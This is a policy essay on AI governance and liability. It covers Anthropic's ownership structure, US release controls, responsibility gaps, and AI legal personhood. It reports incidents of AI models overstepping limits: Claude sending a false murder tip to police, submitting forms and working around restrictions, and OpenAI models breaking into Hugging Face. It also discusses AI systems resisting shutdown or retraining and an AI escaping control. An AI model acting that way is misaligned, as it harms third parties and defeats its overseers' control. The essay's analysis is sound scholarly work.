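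They describe AI as checking the state by outpacing regulators and undermining the government's legitimacy, and as checking people by manipulating their choices and eroding their attention. "Check" is an odd word for these effects, which are mostly bad. Synthetic news that confuses voters does not check the government in the constitutional sense, as a court does when it strikes down an unlawful order.

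The difficulty comes from the constitutional model they chose. James Madison, a main designer of the United States Constitution, relied on office-holders wanting to defend their own powers. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote in 1788. A senator resists a president partly because she enjoys having influence. A fraud-detection model has no such motive, so it can't act as this kind of check. An AI system with real ambition could, but giving it a recognised constitutional role would alarm most people, including those who fear active loss of control.

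Every mechanism that Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest restrains AI or the people behind it, and none gives an AI system powers to use against anyone else. They arrange the mechanisms in two layers, which they present as combining Thomas Jefferson's preference for local liberty with Alexander Hamilton's preference for a strong central government.

The distributed layer would spread decisions about AI among many bodies, so that communities could experiment with AI or assess a proposed system and veto it. Open-source, public and private models would compete. People could override high-stakes AI decisions, and any authority given to an AI system would expire unless somebody renewed it.

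The centralised layer deals with dangers too large for a town or a firm. Organisations that deploy AI would owe a legal duty to the people it affects, much as directors owe one to shareholders. Independent bodies could demand documents and punish violations. Governments would build public AI infrastructure so that they and their citizens did not depend entirely on companies. Some decisions would be off limits to AI, and the suggested examples are criminal sentencing and asylum.

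The expiry rule, which works like McCubbins's sunset clauses, would do the most good in the benefits office. A local veto fits badly there because if one town rejected the system and the next accepted it, two people with the same condition could get different answers under a national statute. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge a more general risk of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall, and they want the central bodies to be small and have real authority.

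They also propose to score policies by how much room the policies leave for people to flourish ("aspiration") and by how well the system holds together under strain ("stability"). Possible indicators include the rate at which people start companies, public trust and market concentration. These figures might show one company's growing dominance, but they probably wouldn't show slow drift in a disability test, the kind of change the actor view is supposed to help people notice.

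A persistent weakness of the actor view is that it can shift attention from an AI system's owners to the system itself. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues have an answer because they count ownership among the checks that enterprises have on AI. A company that owns a model can retrain it, limit it or shut it down.

That is a check when the owner dislikes what the system does, but when the owner is content, the system extends the owner's power. A lender whose model overcharges poor borrowers has full legal power to correct it but no commercial reason to. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recognise such cases. They describe employers who use algorithms to set pay and schedules faster than workers can organise a response, and they attribute the gain in power to the enterprise. But they give no rule for deciding when to attribute power to an enterprise and when to attribute it to its AI.

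The test that separated influence from control could also be used to decide who holds power here. If the lender wanted fairer prices and the model's prices became fairer as a result, the lender held the power all along. If the lender tried and failed, because nobody could find the cause or the business had come to depend on the model as it was, it makes more sense to treat the model as a separate centre of power. The answer may differ between two lenders that use the same software.

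### Terms for an expert delegate

In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) considers only when the people who govern AI should hand part of that work to AI systems, and sidesteps the question of whether AI is an actor. The method applies more widely, because it comes from the old problem of overseeing agencies that know more than the legislatures that created them and may drift from their purpose.

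American law limits what Congress may delegate to agencies. A statute must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and on questions of major importance Congress must be especially explicit. Caputo suggests similar limits for AI. On matters such as the levels of risk that count as critical and the use of autonomous AI by armed forces, people might keep the decisions for themselves, or at least give detailed instructions and supervise closely.

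Once a delegation is lawful, procedures such as public comment constrain the agency. A judge who knows nothing about chemistry can still notice that an agency ignored half the evidence. The agency must also give its actual reasons, and courts reject justifications it constructs afterwards. Caputo wants AI systems to meet comparable requirements and to take account of what people tell them. None of this assumes that delegation is a mistake, since Congress could not do its agencies' work itself without ceasing to be a representative legislature.

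Some of these limits are weaker in practice than they sound. The Supreme Court has rarely struck down a statute for lacking an intelligible principle, and the best-known cases date from 1935. A statute that set the standard as "substantial difficulty in walking" would very likely pass. The major questions doctrine is stricter, but courts apply it to one decision at a time, and no single ten-metre cut in the qualifying distance looks major. To notice small cuts adding up, a reviewer would have to compare each draft with the guidance that applied when the legislature last considered the matter, rather than with last year's text.

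The duty to give reasons faces a different problem. A language model can produce a persuasive justification for any outcome in seconds, whereas a human agency has limited time to invent one, so requiring the actual reasons becomes more important and harder to enforce. Caputo is hopeful because researchers can study a model's internal activity and read the working text it writes before it answers. If those techniques become reliable, they would add to what a tribunal can learn by having a system decide the same file again.

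Caputo gives three applications. An AI system could propose the threshold at which a company must run a full risk evaluation, and an accountable person would decide whether to accept it. It could choose where to spend a limited budget for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), as long as it explained its choices and people approved any drastic change. It could also help ration computing power among users, who might then need enforceable rights to their share.

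Companies now make all of these decisions, so the analogy with agencies is incomplete. Agencies follow administrative procedure because courts can overturn their decisions if they don't. A company that adopts the same procedure voluntarily can drop it when business is bad. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and grants that administrative law fits many AI problems poorly. Administrative law seems most useful where a public body delegates to AI, as in the benefits office, or where a statute gives someone outside the company the right to object.

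### Anthropic's shares and the people behind them

Anthropic shows how differently the three approaches work. Its stock began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits.

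Ordinary investors get very little say. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total. Holders of those shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, according to the original filing, which Lichtenberg (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

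An analyst who holds the instrumental view will look first at which people are in control. The trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. If most of the founders can't agree, their share's votes are divided in the same proportion as the public shareholders' votes. So four of the seven founders can presumably decide how the share is voted, and two could if only three remained. Lichtenberg reports that the share disappears once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows any attempt by outsiders to take over the board.

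The trust is the main restraint on the founders, but its strength is unclear. One of its five seats is empty, and its members include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. The founders helped choose the first trustees. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which looks to him like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

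Some parties have influence over Anthropic without holding votes. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for the company to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic has also committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). Even if shareholders can't remove the founders, the company still has to pay for those leases, and delaying a profitable model would make that harder.

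Formal authority failed at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. This is an uncomfortable precedent for Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, who model human override of AI on a board's power to overrule executives. It also complicates the argument about coups, because the employees' ability to refuse work helped the chief executive defeat the board. If AI did most of a company's research, employees would lose that leverage, whether they wanted to rescue a chief executive or stop one.

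Frazier had seen no explicit requirement in the filing that the board decide whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model. OpenAI's written rules are clearer. Its chief executive or a designated alternative decides, and a safety committee of the non-profit that controls the company can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, but the company's governance structure specifies who elects whom in much more detail than who can block a release.

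### The government's hand on releases

In 2026 the US government gained a say in that decision as well. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

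Early government access to AI models could both lower and raise the risk of a coup. Davidson and his co-authors want closer supervision of AI developers as one safeguard, and a government that can hold back a model can stop a company's leaders from racing ahead. But early access also gives officials and the developer a period when only they have the system. Thirty days is probably too short to matter much with present models. It would matter more if a month's lead in hacking or weapons design were decisive, and a government that could extend the period at will would be harder to trust with early access.

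Under the actor view, the focus is Claude, Anthropic's family of models, even though the company's classes of stock divide power only among people and organisations. Mowshowitz reads the business plan as centred on having AI improve AI, and thinks the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Suppose Claude writes most of the code for its successor, runs the safety tests and drafts the summary that goes to the board. The four directors chosen by the trust would be in much the same position as the senior official who changes two sentences of the guidance and signs it. Ownership would be a weak check, because the owners would know the model mainly through reports it had helped to write. An outside body with the power to demand the underlying records would be a stronger check.

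On the same view, the June order was the state checking AI, and export controls are on Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' list. The order also tested the government's dependence on AI. The government kept two leading models off the market for 19 days, so it could evidently still do without them at that point. But the order went to a company, which carried it out, so someone who holds the instrumental view can fully describe the episode as one group of people restraining another, without counting AI as a party.

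Of the three approaches, only administrative law addresses how the government acquired this power and on what terms it uses it. Congress passed export controls to regulate what leaves the country. Using them to decide which models a company may offer arguably raises a major question, which would require clear authorization from Congress. American law also exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on public comment and court review, so the procedures that Caputo relies on are largely missing. If officials used AI to test new models within the 30 days, they would be delegating part of a power whose limits are uncertain.

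The voluntary framework doesn't fill the gap. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that the administration would not disclose how the framework works. Developers therefore have no published standard for what would get a model withdrawn, and people who think the government let a dangerous model through can't challenge its reasons because it hasn't stated any.

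## Who answers when a delegated decision causes harm

On 18 July 2026, an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can submit tips about killings. The model filled in the site's form as though it were someone who might have information. The tip went to the site's spam, and no detective saw it.

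According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. The police department called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another 9 to warn the police, so the delay was mostly a failure of monitoring.

### An explanation, a sanction and a payment

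Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have, or worked around technical restrictions. The company notified each government agency involved, briefed the White House and said that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly because the organisations asked it to. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders have to take much of the company's assessment on trust.

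Accountability also requires consequences. The police could criticise Anthropic, but the company chose its own remedies. It shut down the testing process, added a validation step, began modifying its training and cut off Claude's internet access in all internal tests until its monitoring improved. But IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosures also prompted a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems.

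Responsibility is also easier to assign if someone's job was to notice the problem. After earlier incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, US Rep. Casar's office asked the company who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs. Anthropic's first reply did not address the question, so the office asked again. If nobody had that job, investigators can still blame the company for not assigning it, but they will struggle to find an individual who neglected it.

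Criminal law is of little use in the Philadelphia case. In Pennsylvania, it is a minor offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime when you know you have none. This fairly describes what the model did, but the offence requires a person with that knowledge. Nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic had it, and the model isn't legally a person. Patrick (2026) points out in *Criminal bots. When AI goes rogue, who goes to jail?* that AI systems in general have no legal personality and cannot go to prison.

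Nobody seems to have lost money, so there was little to compensate. But suppose a detective had believed the tip and officers had broken down an innocent man's door. The man would have a decent negligence claim against Anthropic, because a company that lets a model carry out tasks on randomly selected live websites can expect it to submit a form it shouldn't. He would not have to prove that anyone foresaw this particular tip.

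It is uncertain whether courts would agree, because few victims have brought the question before them. In July, OpenAI models undergoing a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) called responsibility for such attacks an untested legal question. Hugging Face's chief, Clément Delangue, wanted some way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes, but said his company wouldn't sue for now.

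### Whether there is a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) gave the classic argument that sometimes no one is responsible, in *The responsibility gap*. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns traffic patterns in an office building and one morning strands an executive on an upper floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew enough about what would happen and could have acted differently.
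2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer or the operator has this control.
3. A machine that keeps learning in use can come to behave in ways that neither of them could have predicted or prevented.
4. Neither is then responsible for the harm that this behaviour causes.
5. The machine can't be responsible either, so nobody is.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

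The third premise needs an update. Most language models stop learning before their developers release them, and their behaviour is hard to predict for other reasons, such as the variety of situations in which people use them. This doesn't weaken the argument much, because the argument depends only on the behaviour being unpredictable.

The first premise is more doubtful, because "control over an outcome" could mean control over the particular event or control over the risk. A drunk driver can't predict whether he will hit anyone, but he is responsible because he chose to take a known risk. The same is true of a company that lets a model act freely on live websites. If control over the risk is enough, a responsibility gap remains only when nobody could reasonably have anticipated that kind of harm, or when people anticipated it and were right to take the risk. Such cases exist with older technology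 too. For example, a new drug may have a side effect that no sensible trial would have detected.

Matthias's argument doesn't cover the gradual cut in the benefits office's qualifying walking distance, even though no single official seems to be to blame, because the office could have predicted the cut by comparing the new guidance with the old. The gap in responsibility is even smaller for Robodebt, because lawyers had warned Australian officials that the method was unlawful.

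In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs (2022) argues that those who worry about such gaps haven't made clear when they occur, and he asks why a gap would be bad even if one did occur. One worry is that victims might go uncompensated and companies might become careless. Königs thinks society can deal with this without finding anyone blameworthy, as the law often does already when it makes a company pay for damage that wasn't its fault. He is also unpersuaded by philosophers who hold that soldiers may fight justly only if somebody can take responsibility for the civilians they kill, a condition that would rule out autonomous weapons.

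He seems right about compensation and incentives, but money doesn't address the desire to punish. The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that robots could create a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a death but can find no suitable target. Danaher worried partly that they would then pick an unsuitable one.

### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this error in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's cases include Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the crew had to fly by hand in conditions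 they had rarely practised. They made serious errors, but years of automation had also left them less prepared to take over.

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the manufacturer's emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been watching a video on her phone, so she was partly to blame. But her job was to watch a machine that nearly always drove correctly, and people are bad at staying alert when they rarely need to step in.

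The benefits officer is in a similar position at the recommendation stage, because she has too many files to check properly. If a wrongful refusal becomes a scandal, her signature will be on the file, and the office can say that a human made the final decision. Requiring human review can therefore make accountability worse if it puts a person's name on decisions she didn't have enough time to make.

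A tribunal could guard against this by looking at what the reviewer could have done. An officer who had an hour for the file and ignored the physiotherapist's letter deserves some blame. If she had ten minutes and the system didn't show her the letter, responsibility belongs with the manager who set the workload, and perhaps with the vendor.

### Moffatt and the airline's chatbot

A small Canadian case tested the opposite strategy of blaming the machine. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. But according to another page on the site, the airline didn't give such discounts after travel. Air Canada refused to pay him.

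In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

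The tribunal handles small claims and its rulings don't bind other courts, but those courts would find its reasoning hard to reject, because a customer can't be expected to know which parts of a company's website the company stands behind. The case was also easy because Moffatt had saved a screenshot, the correct policy was on record and the loss was simple to calculate. Someone refused benefits may have none of these advantages.

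### Four ways to allocate the cost

Moffatt had to show that the airline was careless. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so the victim does not have to prove what went wrong inside a complicated system. Strict liability can also give the defendant better incentives.

Suppose the benefits office's system decides 100,000 claims a year and wrongly refuses 1% of them. If each wrongful refusal costs the claimant £2,000, the total loss is £2 million. Extra testing would cost the office £400,000 and halve the errors, saving claimants £1 million. An office that had to pay for every error would buy the testing. Under a negligence rule, it would have to compensate claimants only if they could persuade a court that a reasonable office would have tested more.

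But if only one in five of those wrongly refused claims compensation, the office's saving from the testing falls to £200,000, and the office no longer has a financial reason to buy the testing. Strict liability works well for car crashes and exploding boilers because the victims know they have been harmed. In a benefits office, it would need audits that find wrongful refusals without waiting for complaints and trigger payment automatically.

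Strict liability for AI alone could also discourage an office from using a system that makes fewer mistakes than its staff. If human officers wrongly refused 2% of claims and the system 1%, the office might keep the officers because it would have to pay only for the system's mistakes. Liability should depend on the harm, whether a person or an AI made the decision.

Another model is employer's liability, under which a company has to pay when an employee wrongs someone in the course of work, even if the company chose and supervised the employee well. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes treating an algorithm much like an employee when a company controls it and seeks to benefit from its work. A court would still have to decide what counts as a wrong by software that may have no intentions. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggest judging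 AI by objective standards of conduct, which compare its behavior with what a reasonable person would have done. A reasonable person would not have sent the Philadelphia tip, so under this approach nobody needs to determine what Claude knew.

An employer usually escapes liability if the employee was acting for purely private ends. That exception would seldom help an AI company at present. Fortune reports that Anthropic describes most of the behaviours in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. An employee who breaks a rule to get the job done is usually still doing the employer's work. The employer is harder to identify when a benefits office assigns the work but the vendor trained the system and can retrain it. A court might have to split the liability between them, as courts sometimes do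 when an agency lends a worker to another firm.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, looks instead to agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. These rules don't apply directly to AI. The standard American summary defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree to it. It treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which is the instrumental view. Kolt borrows the principles of agency law to work out what people should expect of AI systems that act for them.

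A user might tell a system to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Kolt asks whether the system may use any website it likes, when it should report back or seek consent, and whether it may pass some of the work to other people or systems. A human in that position would have duties to stay within her authority, keep her principal informed and put the principal's interests ahead of her own. These duties give designers and courts more specific guidance than an instruction to be safe.

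Kolt also explains why incentives, monitoring and penalties, the usual ways of enforcing such duties, may fail. They were developed for people and may work poorly on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. His proposals therefore include new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI systems more visible to their overseers and to assign liability for what the systems do. Duties of loyalty are also limited because they mainly protect the principal. If the office wants to spend less, a perfectly loyal system may refuse more claims, so the claimant needs protection from both the system and its principal.

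The last model compensates victims without establishing who was at fault. New Zealand's accident compensation scheme has paid for injuries from accidents on this basis since 1974, and in exchange people largely give up the right to sue for them. American nuclear law, dating from 1957, makes reactor operators fund compensation in advance through insurance and a shared pool. *Who Goes to Jail When AI Kills?* (Sentinel Intelligence, 2026), an anonymous newsletter essay, recommends both as precedents for a case in which an AI system escapes and blacks out a city. They suit that case fairly well, because the damage could exceed any one company's assets and tracing the cause could take years. But paying everyone regardless of fault also removes much of the pressure on a company to explain its conduct. Higher levies on riskier companies could restore some of that pressure, provided somebody can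 measure the risk.

### European and American law in December 2026

The European Union (EU) is about to extend strict liability to AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The maker of a defective product must pay for death, injury, property damage and data loss, without proof of fault. Where technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume one if the claimant shows it is likely. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't have helped Moffatt and won't help a person wrongly refused a benefit.

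In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law that would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims involving AI, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on those who build and use high-risk systems, with fines for breaches, but compensation mostly comes from other laws.

European data-protection law has gone further on who decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use when considering loans, and it argued that the banks made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. The ruling partly recognises the kind of power that the actor view describes, because it treats producing the score as a decision even though the bank formally approves or refuses the loan, but the duties fall on SCHUFA,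 a company, rather than on the scoring system.

The United States has no general federal law on AI liability, so most claims depend on ordinary tort and contract law and on state statutes. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination claim to proceed in 2024 against the vendor of software that screens job applicants. The judge reasoned that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, so it could be liable as their legal agent. Under this reasoning, rejected applicants may have a claim against the vendor when, as often happens, the employer blames the software and the vendor says that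 it only sells tools.

American public bodies are harder to sue for damages, because governments are immune from many such claims unless a statute allows them. In most countries, the main remedy for someone refused an allowance is still an appeal, which can get her the allowance but usually won't punish anyone or change the system for the next claimant.

### The proposal for electronic persons

In *They can book trips and manage work projects*, Chesterman (2026) argues that the law can deal with many mistakes by AI agents, and that harder questions arise when delegation becomes loss of control. All the rules above depend on a claimant being able to find a company or public body responsible for the system. If an AI system ran on rented servers and paid its own bills, there might be nobody responsible for it, or nobody a court could reach. This is one reason to consider whether the system itself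 could be a legal person.

In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution by 396 votes to 123 that asked the Commission to consider, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution also discussed compulsory insurance and compensation funds, which would presumably have paid for the damage.

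More than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics objected in an open letter the next year that the proposal overestimated what robots could do and owed too much to science fiction. They also argued that no existing model of legal personality fit. Robots with the status of human beings would acquire human rights such as dignity, while the status of a company or a trust assumes that people direct it. The Commission never acted on the idea, and in 2020 Parliament itself stated that AI systems should not have legal personality.

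The first objection is weaker now, because AI systems can do far more than the experts allowed for. The point about companies holds up better, and Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant (2017) made a fuller case along those lines in *Of, for, and by the people*. They accept that a legal system could make an AI system a legal person, since personhood is a bundle of rights and duties and legislators can grant some without the rest. But they argue that this would do more harm than good, because people could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability, and those whom an artificial person wronged might have no effective way to hold it to account.

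Suppose an electronic person has £1 million in its fund and causes £10 million of damage. If only the electronic person is liable, its victims recover a tenth of their losses, and the company that built it and took the profits pays nothing more. If the company is also liable, the victims can recover as much as they could without the electronic person, so creating one adds little beyond administrative work. Limited companies can already leave victims undercompensated in the same way, and courts and regulators have spent more than a century developing rules on capital, insurance and directors' duties to contain the problem.

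Software might be able to gain something like legal personhood without new legislation. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that, under some American company statutes, a founder could create a limited liability company whose rules require it to follow a program's decisions, then leave the company with no members. Others dispute that courts would accept such a company.

### Rights as a safety measure

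Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) argues that current law would put people in a prisoner's dilemma with future AI systems that have goals of their own and could do people serious harm. The law treats such a system as property, so its owners may switch it off or retrain it whenever they like. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist or to strike first, and people who foresee that have a reason to switch it off sooner. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace.

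Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for certain wrongs. People and AI systems could then trade with each other, and each would have something to lose from a conflict. They don't think a right not to be switched off would achieve this on its own, since it would give people little in return.

The logic can be written as an inequality. Let g be what the system gains from trade each year, r the rate at which it discounts the future, p its chance of winning a conflict and V the value of winning. Peace is the better choice for the system if

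g / r > pV

With g at 5, r at 5% and V at 150, peace is worth 100. If the system has a 40% chance of winning, an attack is worth 60, so it prefers to trade. If its chance rises to 90%, an attack is worth 135, so it prefers to attack. These figures are invented and ignore the damage from a failed attack, but they illustrate why the argument is most convincing for systems about as powerful as people and less so for those powerful enough to expect to win.

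Salib and Goldstein can answer that g might grow as well. Even a system that is better than people at everything gains by leaving some tasks to people and concentrating on what it does best, just as a surgeon who types quickly still hires a typist. That answer is weaker if the system can copy itself, because another copy might do the work for less than a person needs to live on. Property rights would also let AI systems accumulate wealth legally, and wealth brings influence over rules. Granting these rights to prevent a violent seizure of power could therefore speed up the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

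This counts against the assumption that personhood could only benefit the AI system or its owner. It doesn't give a reason to grant rights to present systems, which don't clearly have lasting goals that trade could satisfy.

### Bills against personhood

Several American states have preemptively denied personhood to AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, and Utah passed a similar law in 2024. A more detailed bill, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from owning property, marrying or serving as company officers, and hold owners and developers responsible for harm the systems cause.

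The Ohio bill's provisions on owners and developers are probably its most useful part. Its ban on AI personhood removes one possible excuse but doesn't determine who pays, and the California statute deals with that excuse without declaring anything about what AI is. The Ohio bill's declaration that AI is non-sentient also seems unwise, because whether an AI system can feel anything is a factual question that a legislature can't settle by vote. The legislature could instead deny AI systems legal standing for practical reasons and leave the question of sentience open.

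Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in a statement on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risked obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant reach a similar conclusion on secular grounds. Air Canada's defence shows that the risk is real, but the airline tried that defence without any law on AI personhood to support it. People can obscure their responsibility by blaming software whatever its legal status, so refusing personhood is at best part of the remedy.

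### Punishing something that can be copied

Even a legal person is accountable only if a sanction can affect it, and the usual sanctions fit AI systems poorly. A fine works only if the system owns something. Prison takes away years of a person's life, but a company can start another copy of an imprisoned model in seconds. A court could order the company to delete the copy that sent the Philadelphia tip, but identical copies would keep running, and that copy probably finished its work minutes after submitting the form.

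Deterrence also requires that the system expect the sanction and change its behaviour because of it. A system trained to complete tasks might take account of a fine that made a task harder to complete. Otherwise, the threat is just more text in its instructions. Engineers could train a system to avoid whatever the law punishes, but its behaviour would then come from the training, and they could train it to behave properly without the punishment.

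Some aims of punishment, such as protecting the public, may be easier to achieve with software than with people. Imprisoning one burglar doesn't stop the others, but a developer can correct a fault in every copy of a model at once, and a regulator who has a model withdrawn stops all the copies under the developer's control. The US government did much the same when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. These measures work whether or not the system can pay a fine or fear punishment. But the order has to go to the developer, who also bears the cost.

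If the law treated the model as the offender, the developer might easily avoid the consequences by retiring that model, expressing regret and releasing a successor trained by the same methods. Dishonest directors do something similar when they wind up a company that owes money and start another with the same staff. A sanction on the developer that stays in force when it replaces a model is harder to avoid.

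### Power without personhood

The actor view doesn't require legal personhood. A criminal gang can be a societal actor because shopkeepers plan around it, treat its demands as decisions and can't easily avoid it, yet no country registers it as a legal person. A dormant company with no staff is a legal person, but everybody can ignore it. A large corporation has both power and legal personhood, but one doesn't follow from the other.

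Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call AI a societal actor, but they say explicitly that this does not attribute personhood to it. They also don't claim that it settles who is accountable for AI. They point out that company law lets firms deploy AI widely without making clear who is responsible when the systems in effect make the decisions, and they offer their model as a way to see such problems as questions about how to allocate power. Courts and legislatures still have to choose between negligence, strict liability and the other rules.

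The actor view can still help an investigation into a wrongful refusal, because it leads investigators to ask how much the office had come to depend on the system and whether anyone could still have overruled it. The answers could show that the officer who signed the letter had no real control. The office would still have to pay the claimant, and the next person to question would be whoever decided that an officer could check forty files in a day.
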